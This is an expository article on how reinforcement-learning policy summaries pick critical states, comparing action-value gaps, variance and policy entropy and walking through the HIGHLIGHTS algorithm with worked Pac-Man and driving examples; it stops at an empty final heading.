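# Choosing critical states for agent summaries by action-value gap and policy entropy

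## What is a critical state, and why show people only a few?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives numerical rewards as it acts and learns to make their total as large as possible. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, steer simulated cars and make simulated robots walk. Training produces a policy, a rule for acting in every situation. When the policy is stored in a neural network, people cannot simply read it to learn how the agent behaves. They can instead look at a policy summary, a short set of clips or states selected to show the agent's behavior. One family of methods selects critical states, those in which the choice of action matters greatly to the outcome, and finds them by scoring states with quantities that the agent has already learned.

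An agent acts far more often than anyone can watch, so a summary has to leave out most of what it does. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) ran each of their simulated highway drivers for 10,000 time steps and showed people ten states from each run. Most of a long recording is uneventful. In their example, a self-driving car on an open highway with no vehicle nearby can hold its speed, slow a little or turn slightly and it makes no difference, but if the car directly in front slams on its brakes, the self-driving car has to slow down at once. Somebody with a minute to judge the car learns much more from the braking than from the open highway.

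A performance figure does not show people where an agent will fail. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without an accident. The passenger still does not know which situations the car cannot handle, and may discover one on the road too late to recover.

### States, actions and values

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the standard terms, which a three-second drive can illustrate. At each time step the agent is in a state, here the position and speed of its own car and of the cars around it. It takes an action (brake, hold speed or speed up) and one step later receives a reward, which is always a single number. Suppose the reward is 1 for each second at cruising speed or above, 0 for each second spent braking, and −100 for a collision, which ends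 the drive early.

The agent's goal is to maximise the return it can expect. The return adds up all the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. With γ = 0.9, three seconds of cruising give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

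A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. The Q-value, or action value, is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\,]$$

The action *a* need not be one that the policy would ever choose. Q-values therefore put a number on the alternatives as well as on what the agent actually does, and a measure of how much a choice matters needs exactly that. Let the policy in the example hold speed whenever the road ahead is clear. At the start of the three seconds the Q-values are:

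| Action taken now | Open road | Car ahead braking hard |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |
| Hold speed | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 1 − 90 = −89 |
| Speed up | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | −100 |

Behind the braking car, holding speed earns 1 in the first second and causes a collision in the next, with the penalty discounted from −100 to −90. Speeding up causes the collision immediately. The best and worst actions differ by 1 on the open road and by 101.71 behind the braking car. The open road is the better state, since its best action is worth 2.71 against 1.71, but whether a state is critical depends on how much the choice of action matters, not on how good the state is.

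Anyone can work out the Q-values by hand in a world this small. A real agent has to learn estimates of them, which may differ from the true values. One way is to average the returns that followed each action in each state; the average approaches the true value as the number of visits grows. Separate averages become impractical when there are very many states, so designers use a function with far fewer parameters than states, commonly a neural network. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the output of such a network "only a parameterized estimate of the true Q-function". Any error in the estimate carries over into every importance score that uses Q-values.

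The last term is policy entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state. The measure goes back to Shannon (1948), *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and for a policy it reads:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

If the policy always brakes in some state, braking has probability 1, the other actions have probability 0, and the entropy is 0. (A term with probability 0 counts as 0.) If it gives each of the three actions a probability of one third, the entropy is log 3, about 1.10 with natural logarithms, which is the maximum for three actions. A policy that brakes 90% of the time and chooses each of the other two actions equally often has an entropy of about 0.39. Entropy measures only how strongly the policy favours some actions over others. Unlike a Q-value, it doesn't measure what the actions lead to.

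### What goes into a summary

Amir and Amir (2018) defined the selection problem in *HIGHLIGHTS*, and later work has largely kept their definition. The task is to choose *k* trajectories from recordings of an agent, where each trajectory consists of *l* consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. The budget *k* represents the time and mental effort a viewer can be expected to give. For agents playing a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir used five trajectories of 40 states each.

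They saw two drawbacks to letting people watch the whole recording. Much of what an agent does doesn't interest a viewer; their example is a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. Long recordings also take time, so people may give up early or stop paying attention, and then miss the states that mattered. Even a patient viewer couldn't solve this by studying the policy situation by situation. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) point out in *Summarizing agent strategies* that a self-driving car bases its decisions on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of several kinds of sensor, and that even an experienced driver will never have met, or thought of, many of the combinations.

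Amir and colleagues also describe a version of the problem without a fixed budget, where the goal is to find the smallest summary with some guaranteed property, such as coverage of the range of states the agent can meet. This version suits cases where completeness matters more than the viewer's time, because the summary can be any length. Most methods in this field fix the length and accept that something will be left out, so the choice of what to show depends entirely on the rule that ranks the states.

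Agent summaries usually show clips because a single frame seldom shows what the agent is doing. Amir and Amir remark that one second of a self-driving car reveals little. Similarly, a still of Pac-Man beside a ghost doesn't show how he got there or whether he escapes. Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, therefore also includes the states around each important state. Huang and colleagues instead showed the policy's behaviour in ten individual states, but their simulator shows the road from above, so one picture already contains the surrounding traffic. For agents without a body, such as a program that gives investment advice, Amir and colleagues suggest text or plots of financial trends with the agent's actions listed beside them.

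A summary also differs from an explanation of a single decision. In Amir and colleagues' medical example, an explanation would give the reasons, after the fact, that an agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each, before anyone relies on the agent. It gives no reasons, so a viewer has to infer them from the examples or look elsewhere.

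### Where the choice of action matters

In 2018, two groups proposed ranking states by how much the choice of action matters and showing people the highest-ranked ones. Amir and Amir illustrate this with driving. Which turn to take in a city is unimportant if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time, while missing a highway exit can cause a long delay. They add that a summary of only uninterrupted highway driving would teach people very little about how the car behaves when another car cuts into its lane. Huang and colleagues, who were working on trust in robots, start from the premise that in many tasks a few states decide the outcome, and the robot's choice of action makes little difference in most others.

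Wang and colleagues made this observation in 2015, before it was used in summaries. They trained an agent on Enduro, an Atari driving game, and examined which parts of the screen influenced two components of its network, one that estimates how good the state is and one that compares the actions. The component that compares actions responded strongly to the picture when a car was immediately ahead, but little when there were no cars in front, since the choice of action was then practically irrelevant. They used the observation to design a network that learns the value of a state without having to learn the effect of every action in it.

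In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) built a maze of 121 cells with a column of cliffs down the middle, broken by a single gap. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal on the far side and −1 for falling off a cliff. The learned Q-values for the four directions of movement varied most in the gap, where a step up or down goes off a cliff. In the Atari game Breakout, the same measure identified frames in which the player has to move the paddle to the ball or lose it. It did not identify a frame in which the ball was close but the paddle was already sure to hit it.

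Karino and colleagues also separate critical states from bottlenecks, the states that an agent often passes through when moving between regions. Earlier methods found bottlenecks by counting visits or by analysing the task as a graph. A state is critical when a wrong action there causes a loss that the agent cannot easily recover. A doorway can therefore be a bottleneck without being critical, because an agent that takes a wrong turn there may be able to walk back.

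There is no agreed line between critical and ordinary states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, counts 13 works that summarise a policy with sequences of behaviour and 8 that use critical states, and notes that the definition varies among the 8. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats criticality as a matter of degree, from 0 when all actions have the same expected return to 1 when they differ widely, and allows many functions to measure it. In practice, researchers choose a cutoff. Karino and colleagues called the top tenth of states critical, and Huang and colleagues also drew their ten driving states from the top tenth. The exact cutoff matters less for a summary than the ranking, because a summary has room for only the few states near the top.

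The two 2018 methods measure how critical a state is in different ways. Amir and Amir use the gap between the agent's Q-values for the best and worst actions. Huang and colleagues can use the policy alone, by looking for states where its entropy is low, though they also give a test that uses Q-values. The entropy method assumes that the policy acts more or less at random where little is at stake, and ordinary training may not produce such a policy. Both methods rely on what the agent has learned and use no outside judgement of what is dangerous, so the states in a summary may not be the ones an experienced driver would call critical.

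The main alternative to choosing states by importance is to choose those from which an observer could best reconstruct the agent's whole policy. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) took this approach to convey what a self-driving car is optimising, for instance whether it drives aggressively or defensively. The approach needs a model of how people generalise from examples. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared a model in which the observer infers the agent's rewards and works out its behaviour from them with one in which the observer expects the agent to repeat what it did in similar states. In simulations, summaries built for one kind of observer generally served the other kind worse. Importance scores avoid that risk because they assume nothing about how the viewer reasons. *Bayesian Inverse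 Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) treats this as a weakness, since a score that ignores what people already believe about an agent may select behaviour they expected anyway.

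## How does the gap between best and worst action become a summary?

Amir and Amir rank states by the best-worst gap, which is the agent's highest Q-value in a state minus its lowest:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

In the driving example this importance score is 1 on the open road and 101.71 behind the braking car. Anything that adds the same amount to every action drops out in the subtraction. Amir and Amir's Pac-Man agents, for instance, compute a Q-value as a constant plus a weighted sum of seven features of the state and the action:

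$$Q(s,a) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i f_i(s,a)$$

The constant $w_0$ raises or lowers all the actions together and leaves I(s) unchanged.

The score also doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. Amir and Amir want a summary to include an important state whether the agent handles it well or badly. They compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts watch, though those videos tend to show only successes.

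### A rule for giving advice

The formula is older than policy summaries. *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996) used it to decide when a learning agent should ask a more experienced one for help. Clouse took the gap in the learner's own Q-values as a measure of its confidence. When the gap is small, the values of all the actions are close together, so the learner has little basis for choosing between them and asks for help.

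Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, instead computed the gap from the teacher's Q-values and had the teacher step in when the gap was large. The same formula can measure confidence for a beginner and the importance of a state for an expert because a gap can be small for two reasons. The actions may lead to similar outcomes, or the agent may not yet have learned how they differ. A beginner that starts with equal values for every action has a gap of zero everywhere, even at the edge of a cliff. Training removes most of this ignorance, so a small gap in a well-trained teacher usually means the choice doesn't matter much.

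Torrey and Taylor wanted a trained agent to help another agent, which might perceive the task differently, learn faster, and eventually perhaps to help a person do so. The teacher watches the student and can recommend actions, but only a fixed number of times, partly because a human student would have limited patience. Their rule, importance advising, has a budget of *n* recommendations and a threshold *t*. In every state the student reaches, the teacher computes I(s). If the score is at least *t* and some budget remains, the teacher recommends the action its own policy would take. With *t* = 0, the teacher advises in the first *n* states. They call this version early advising and used it as the baseline.

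Torrey and Taylor tested the rule on two tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car starts at the bottom of a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top. It receives −1 at every step, and later rewards keep their full weight, so a Q-value is minus the expected number of steps still to go. The best-worst gap is therefore how many more steps the car is expected to need after the worst action than after the best. No single push decides an episode, but the gap still rose and fell as the car rocked. The teacher could advise 100 times, fewer than the roughly 150 steps of one well-driven episode. In all four teacher-student pairings they report, importance advising had a small but statistically significant advantage over early advising.

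The thresholds that worked best in Mountain Car ran from 120 to 180, about as many steps as a whole episode takes. One wrong push can hardly add that many steps, so the learned gaps were probably too large, but they still ranked the states well enough to be useful.

In Pac-Man, small dots are worth 10 points and larger power pills 50. A power pill also lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time, at 200 points each. The game ends when a ghost catches him or after 2,000 steps. The teacher's gap between best and worst action peaked periodically during a typical game, because a few moves can lose the game or win a large reward while most matter little. The teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, enough for about half the steps of one well-played game. Students learning alone needed 400 to 800 games.

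The timing of the advice mattered more for some students than for others. Students with a simple description of the game, which limits them to about 2,600 points, benefited a lot from early advising and slightly more from importance advising. Students with a better description can reach about 3,800 points, but their policy is harder to learn. Early advising made no significant difference for them, while importance advising with a threshold of 200 sped up their learning. The best teacher of these students spread its 1,000 pieces of advice over about 20 games.

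In two of the six Pac-Man pairings, importance advising did not differ significantly from early advising. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective, which favors importance advising because early advising has nothing to tune.

Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, showed that the performance of importance advising depends heavily on its threshold. In one Pac-Man experiment a threshold of 100 worked, but at 250 the teacher gave so little advice that the student did about as badly as one with no teacher. With a very low threshold, the teacher uses up its advice budget in the first few games, so importance advising becomes early advising. The researchers also tested importance advising on a fight between two units in the strategy game StarCraft, with 50 pieces of advice.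 It did better than no advice, but not significantly better than early advising.

A different rule did better in both Pac-Man and StarCraft. The student announced its intended action, and the teacher gave advice only if the state was important and the intended action was a mistake. Even in an important state, advice is wasted on a student who would have acted correctly anyway. Summaries chosen by importance can waste space in a similar way, because the score doesn't account for what the viewer already expects.

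*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared teachers and students as judges of importance, again in Pac-Man. When the teacher used its own gap to pick important states and corrected mistakes there, students averaged 3,056 points after 200 games, against 2,688 under the next best rule. Under two other rules, the student asked for help based on its own gap, either when it was large (an important state) or when it was small (Clouse's sign of uncertainty). Neither differed significantly from a teacher that corrected every mistake until its budget ran out. Amir and colleagues attribute this to the student's noisy estimates. When Pac-Man is beside a power pill with a ghost approaching, a beginner's Q-values may not show the large gap that a trained agent's do.

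Amir and Amir cite the advising experiments as evidence that the measure is useful. Those experiments support the idea that the gap finds states where a learning program gains from advice, but they don't establish that people learn most about an agent by watching it in those states. Testing that would require human participants.

### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

An advising teacher and a summary can each cover only a few states, so both need the ones that matter most. The teacher must decide on the spot, because advice is useless once the moment has passed, and so it needs a threshold. People watch a summary only after it is complete, so an algorithm can accept a clip and discard it when a better one comes along. HIGHLIGHTS therefore has no threshold to tune. It keeps the *k* best clips so far in a priority queue, which gives quick access to the lowest-scoring entry. A new state must beat that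 entry's score, which rises as the algorithm sees more of the agent's behaviour.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start a simulation and let the agent act according to its policy. Add each state, with the agent's action, to a rolling list of the most recent *l* states, and delete the oldest entry when the list is full.
2. Compute I(s) for the current state from the agent's own Q-values.
3. If the queue holds fewer than *k* clips, or if I(s) is higher than the lowest score in the queue, give the state a place. When the queue is already full, remove the clip with the lowest score to make room.
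4. Record only the score at first. After a set number of further states, copy the rolling list into the new place. The clip now contains the important state together with the states before and after it.
5. After giving a state a place, wait a set interval before considering any other state.
6. When the simulation ends, start another, and stop after the planned number.

Amir and Amir used these settings for Pac-Man:

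| Parameter | Value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | 5 | Clips in the summary |
| *l* | 40 | States in each clip |
| States after | 10 | States in the clip that follow the important one |
| Interval | 50 | States to wait before considering another |
| Simulations | 50 | Games the agent plays |

Each clip has 29 states before the important one and 10 after it. In this version of the game, Pac-Man needs four moves to get from one small dot to the next, so a clip covers about ten dots and stops two or three dots after the important state. Viewers mostly see how Pac-Man got into the situation and little of how he dealt with it.

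The interval keeps clips from overlapping. If the algorithm adds state 1,000 to the summary, the clip runs from state 971 to state 1,010. The next state it can consider is 1,050, whose clip would begin at 1,021. Since each clip is 40 states long, any interval of 40 or more would prevent overlap.

The finished summary has 200 states. If games last at most 2,000 steps, as in Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the algorithm selects those 200 from up to 100,000.

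### An example with two clips

Suppose a summary has room for two clips, and we leave the interval aside for now. The agent visits five states, with the scores below. Pac-Man is near a power pill in two of them, and a ghost is close in the other three.

| State | Score | Situation | Queue afterwards | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Power pill | 3 (pill) | – |
| 2 | 8 | Ghost near | 3 (pill), 8 (ghost) | – |
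| 3 | 5 | Power pill | 5 (pill), 8 (ghost) | 3 (pill) |
| 4 | 9 | Ghost near | 8 (ghost), 9 (ghost) | 5 (pill) |
| 5 | 8.5 | Ghost near | 8.5 (ghost), 9 (ghost) | 8 (ghost) |

The first two states enter because there is still room. The third beats the lowest score in the queue, 3, and takes its place. The fourth pushes out the remaining power pill, and the fifth replaces one ghost encounter with another that scores slightly higher. The summary ends with two ghost encounters and nothing about how the agent uses power pills. Each comparison involves only two scores, so the algorithm has no means of noticing that the two remaining clips show much the same thing. (Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, adds a comparison of the states themselves.)

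The interval makes the summary depend on the order in which states arrive. Without it, the queue would always end up with the highest scores of the whole run. Suppose the state scoring 9 comes only 30 states after the one scoring 5, and the others are far apart. The algorithm accepts the 5 and is still waiting out the interval when the 9 arrives, so it skips the 9, the highest score of the run. Later the 8.5 replaces the 5, and the summary ends up with 8 and 8.5.

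The algorithm selects the first state in a critical stretch of play that beats the lowest score in the queue, even if a more critical state follows a moment later. Running many simulations reduces this problem. As the lowest score in the queue rises, only states close to a peak can beat it, so the clips move closer to the most critical moments. More simulations also replace weak early entries. The first state of the first game, for example, always enters the queue, whatever its score, because the queue is empty.

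Implementers should check what happens at the end of a game, because the published pseudo-code neither empties the rolling list nor resets the waiting period between simulations. If a ghost catches Pac-Man four states after an important one, the clip would continue with the first six states of the next game. This is unlikely to be rare, since a ghost is often about to catch Pac-Man in important states.

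### What the method needs and what it costs

HIGHLIGHTS needs a supply of states and the agent's Q-value for every available action in each state it scores. A simulator can supply both by letting the agent play. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm also generalises easily to work offline. It could then use a log of past behaviour, provided that the log contains the Q-values or the trained agent is available to recompute them. The method requires no knowledge of the reward function, the environment's rules or the inside of the agent's network. A log limits the summary to situations the agent encountered during recording, which could matter for a car that has seldom driven in snow.

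Scoring a state adds little more than a subtraction and a comparison, because an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value already computes those values. With Amir and Amir's settings, the algorithm stores at most 240 states with their actions: five clips of 40 and the rolling list. Recording everything first and selecting afterwards could require storing 100,000. Amir and Amir chose to select clips while the agent plays because it takes less time and memory. Most of the remaining computation is playing the 50 games.

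The algorithm could also run while the agent is still training, which would make even those games unnecessary. The scores would then be harder to compare, because an agent's Q-values change as it learns, and a gap of 100 early in training may not be equivalent to the same gap at the end. Amir and Amir made their summaries after training had finished, so that the clips reflected the agents' final policies.

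The number and length of the clips in a summary have to fit the task. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared summaries written by a language model with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which they call a standard video-based benchmark. Their agents had to find a key and open a door in a small grid world within 70 steps. The best agent took about 20 steps on average, so a clip of 40 states would usually have been longer than the episode. They instead used a context length of 5 and chose 20 highlights from 300 episodes.

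The method needs Q-values, which some agents don't provide. Admoni and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a common method that trains a network to output only a probability for each action. If a simulator can restart from any chosen state, one can estimate the Q-values by trying each action there, letting the policy continue to the end of the episode, and averaging the returns for each action. The grid-world agents have six actions, so scoring one state this way takes at least six additional simulated runs, and more if the outcomes are random.

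## Which measure of spread should be used?

The best-worst gap uses only the highest and lowest Q-values in a state. Taylor and colleagues point out that the gap can therefore be the same whether the values are evenly spaced or all but the lowest are close to the maximum. Other researchers subtract the second-highest value or the average instead of the lowest, or use a statistic of all the values. These measures can rank the same two states in opposite orders.

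Suppose two states each have three actions. In state P the actions are worth 10, 10 and 0, so two are equally good and the third is a serious mistake. In state R they are worth 10, 9 and 9, so one is slightly better than the others, but none does much harm.

| Measure | State P (10, 10, 0) | State R (10, 9, 9) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst gap | 10 | 1 | The most that one wrong choice can cost |
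| Best-second gap | 0 | 1 | The least that any other choice costs |
| Best-mean gap | 3.33 | 0.67 | The average cost of choosing at random |
| Variance | 22.2 | 0.22 | How much of the variation in the return comes from the choice of action |
| Mean absolute deviation | 4.44 | 0.44 | How far a typical action's value is from the average |

A summary that can include only one of the two states would show P under four of these measures and R under the best-second gap.

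### The gap to the second-best action

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, adapted HIGHLIGHTS to agents that learned the Atari version of Pac-Man from screen images. They scored states by the best-second gap:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \operatorname{secondhighest}_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The gap between the highest and lowest Q-values worked well in a simpler Pac-Man with four actions but not in the Atari game, which has nine, possibly because the agents had hardly tried some of those actions and so the lowest Q-value was arbitrary.

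Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) had already studied the best-second gap in *Increasing the Action Gap*, for agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value. When the gap is small, a small error in the estimates is enough to make such an agent choose the wrong action. In state R, an agent that overestimates one of the weaker actions by more than 1 will take it. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off in which a larger gap makes a wrong choice lose more value but also makes it less likely. A summary built on the best-second gap therefore favours decisions that estimation errors are unlikely to change.

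The size of the gap also depends on how the agent learned. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, an agent can abstain from eating cake and receive nothing, or eat it for a reward of 1 and an even chance of ending up in a bad state for good. Abstaining is better by a small amount ε. The usual Q-value for eating is calculated as if the agent eats once and abstains from then on. Bellemare and colleagues define a learning rule that calculates it as if the agent keeps eating for as long as it stays in the same state. Abstaining is still the best action and has the same value, but the gap grows to ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

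The growth depends on how likely the agent is to stay in its current state, so changing the learning rule can alter the ranking of states as well as their scores. Network design can also affect the gaps. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) increased the gaps of a standard Atari agent by adding an output layer with no learnable parameters.

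### The gap to the average action

Huang and colleagues define a critical state as one in which acting randomly produces a much worse result than acting optimally. Their formula that uses Q-values follows directly, with |A| for the number of actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The second term is the expected return if the agent picks one action at random and then follows its policy. In state P, a third of random choices reduce the return by 10 and the rest do not reduce it, so the average reduction is 3.33. In state R, two thirds of random choices reduce the return by 1.

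Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) generalise this idea in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They define the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the agent's own for the next *n* steps. For an agent that always takes its best action, the loss at *n* = 1 is the best-mean gap, provided the Q-values are correct. Larger values of *n* cover situations where the agent can recover from one mistake but not from several in a row. In the Atari game Beamrider, a single random action usually made little difference, while 16 in a row were usually enough to hurt performance.

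Grushin and colleagues estimate true criticality by restarting the game from a saved state and playing on with random actions, at least ten times for each state and each value of *n*. Collecting the data for 1,000 states from each of four agents took about a week on one desktop-class machine. The main reason to use a gap computed from Q-values instead is that it takes little computation.

### Variance

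Karino and colleagues arrive at their score by asking how much the choice of action reduces uncertainty about the return. Before the agent acts, the return can vary for two reasons. Different actions have different expected returns, and any one action can turn out well or badly by chance. Karino and colleagues take the total variance of the return and subtract the average variance that remains once the agent has chosen an action. What remains is the variance of the Q-values:

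$$\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big] = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose every action in some state leads to a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability. The variance of the return is 100 both before and after the agent chooses an action, so the score is 0. The state is risky, but it is not critical because the agent's choice does not change the risk.

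The formula needs a probability for each action. Karino and colleagues give all actions equal weight, so that the score takes in every available action and not just those the agent favours:

$$I(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s)\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average Q-value in the state. In state P the average is 6.67, the squared differences are 11.1, 11.1 and 44.4, and their mean is 22.2.

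A simplified calculation shows why the variance score in Karino and colleagues' maze peaked at the gap between the cliffs. Suppose a step off a cliff is worth −1 and every other step is worth 0.9. Two of the four moves in the gap lead off a cliff, compared with one in the cells beside the column of cliffs, so the action values have a higher variance in the gap.

| Measure | Gap between the cliffs (0.9, 0.9, −1, −1) | Cell beside a cliff (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −1) |
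|---|---|---|
| Best-worst gap | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Best-second gap | 0 | 0 |
| Best-mean gap | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Variance | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The best-worst gap can't distinguish the crossing from the 20 cells beside the cliffs, because a single fatal move produces the maximum gap. The best-mean gap and the variance both rank the crossing first.

Karino and colleagues also tested whether the score helped the agent learn. They had it take its best-known action 95% of the time in the top tenth of states and explore more elsewhere. Over 100 runs, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. In two harder tasks, Breakout and a simulated two-legged walker, varying the share of critical states between 5% and 50% did not significantly change the results. These experiments support the claim that the choice of action matters in the high-scoring states, but they don't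 compare variance with other measures of spread.

Variance is the same whether a state has one bad action among good ones or one good action among bad ones, a drawback that doesn't show up in the maze. If the second action in P were worth 0 instead of 10, only one safe choice would be left, yet the variance would still be 22.2. The best-mean gap would double to 6.67 and the best-second gap would rise from 0 to 10. The best-worst gap would not change. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) raises a similar objection to the best-worst gap, arguing that a state with several good actions is less critical than one where a single action is clearly superior, even if the gap is equally large. It proposes combining the gap with another quantity, such as how decisive the policy is.

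Grushin and colleagues give a more extreme case with 21 actions. In one state the agent's choice is worth 100 and the other 20 actions are worth −100 each. In another the actions are worth −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100. A random action costs about 190 on average in the state with 20 bad actions and 100 in the state with evenly spaced values. The variances are about 1,814 and 3,667, so variance puts the less dangerous state well ahead. (The best-worst gap is 200 in both.)

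Taylor and colleagues, who tried variance for deciding when a teacher should give advice, had a different concern. Squaring the differences gives extreme values more weight, and it also makes a threshold harder to tune. They therefore tried the mean absolute deviation as well:

$$I(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \big|Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s)\big|$$

This measure has the same units as the reward, but it still doesn't distinguish a state with one good action among bad ones from a state with one bad action among good ones.

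### Weighting by what the agent would do

Spielberg and Azaria's *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* discusses a car on a straight, empty road. Most people would not call this a critical state, even though a sudden turn of the wheel would send the car into a wall. If 19 harmless actions are each worth 10 and one that crashes the car is worth 0, the best-worst gap is 10, the same as in state P, while the variance is 4.75.

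They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, which may be closer to what people regard as critical. In symbols:

$$I(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big)^2, \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Karino and colleagues' derivation also gives this if the action probabilities come from the policy. A driver who swerves once in a thousand decisions gets a score of about 0.1 on the empty road, and a learner who swerves once in five gets 16. The same state can therefore be critical for one agent and not for another.

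If an agent takes a best action 90% of the time and a worse one otherwise, state P scores 9 and state R scores 0.09. If it has learned to always avoid the bad action in P but still picks at random in R, P scores 0 and R scores 0.22, so R ranks higher. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, every state scores 0, so the measure can't select clips.

Spielberg and Azaria also observe that criticality can change as an agent improves. In basketball, being in position for a three-point shot seems less critical for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional. The unweighted measures can change too, because Q-values depend on the policy.

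A similar measure is now used for agents built on language models. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that answers questions by searching the web in several steps. To measure the criticality of a state, they repeatedly sampled the next action from the policy, had the agent take its most likely actions from then on, and computed the standard deviation of the final reward. They measured 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward, while in about a tenth, the standard deviation was above 0.4.

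Shen and colleagues found that high-scoring states also had higher policy entropy, whereas Huang and colleagues look for critical states where entropy is low. A score weighted by the policy finds decisions that the agent might still get wrong, but it leaves out disastrous alternatives that the agent never takes. That is sensible for training, but a viewer deciding whether to trust a self-driving car may also want to see it brake in a situation where it always brakes, which such a score can miss.

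### Many actions, copied actions and continuous actions

Atari's nine joystick actions include four diagonals, and Huber and colleagues note that "left" and "top left" have the same effect in many states of Pac-Man. Duplicate actions like these don't change the game, so they should not affect a good measure of importance, but most of the measures change when they are added.

| Measure | P (10, 10, 0) | P, good action copied (10, 10, 10, 0) | P, bad action copied (10, 10, 0, 0) | R (10, 9, 9) | R, best action copied (10, 10, 9, 9) |
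|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst gap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-second gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best-mean gap | 3.33 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 22.2 | 18.75 | 25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 4.44 | 3.75 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

The best-worst gap is the only measure in the table that never changes when an action is copied. Policy-weighted variance also stays the same if the copies split the original action's probability. The best-mean gap, the variance and the absolute deviation shift somewhat, in a direction that depends on whether the copied action is good or bad.

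The best-second gap is the most vulnerable to duplicate actions, because one copy of the best action reduces it to zero. Huber and colleagues adopted it even though they had noticed interchangeable actions in their game. Wherever "left" is the best move and "top left" does the same thing, the true gap is zero even if every other move leads into a ghost, and any score above zero comes from the network's estimation error. Merging equivalent actions before scoring would remove this problem and keep the gap's advantage of not depending on an unreliable lowest value.

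Continuous actions are an extreme case of the same problem, because every action has neighbours that do almost the same thing. In Huang and colleagues' driving simulator, an action is a change in steering angle between −1 and 1. They divided this range evenly into 200 actions and computed the best-mean gap over them. Using 400 actions would hardly change the mean, but the best-second gap would shrink towards zero as the divisions became finer, because it would compare two almost identical steering changes.

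Dividing the range doesn't work when an agent controls many things at once. The simulated walker has six joints, so 200 divisions per joint would give 64 trillion combinations. Karino and colleagues instead sampled 1,000 actions at random and computed the variance of their Q-values. The high-variance states were those in which the walker would stumble unless it pushed off with one leg while lifting the other and moving it forward. A random sample estimates an average or variance reasonably well, but it can easily miss a narrow range of very good or very bad actions, so gaps that depend on the highest or lowest value are less reliable here.

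### Does the choice make a practical difference?

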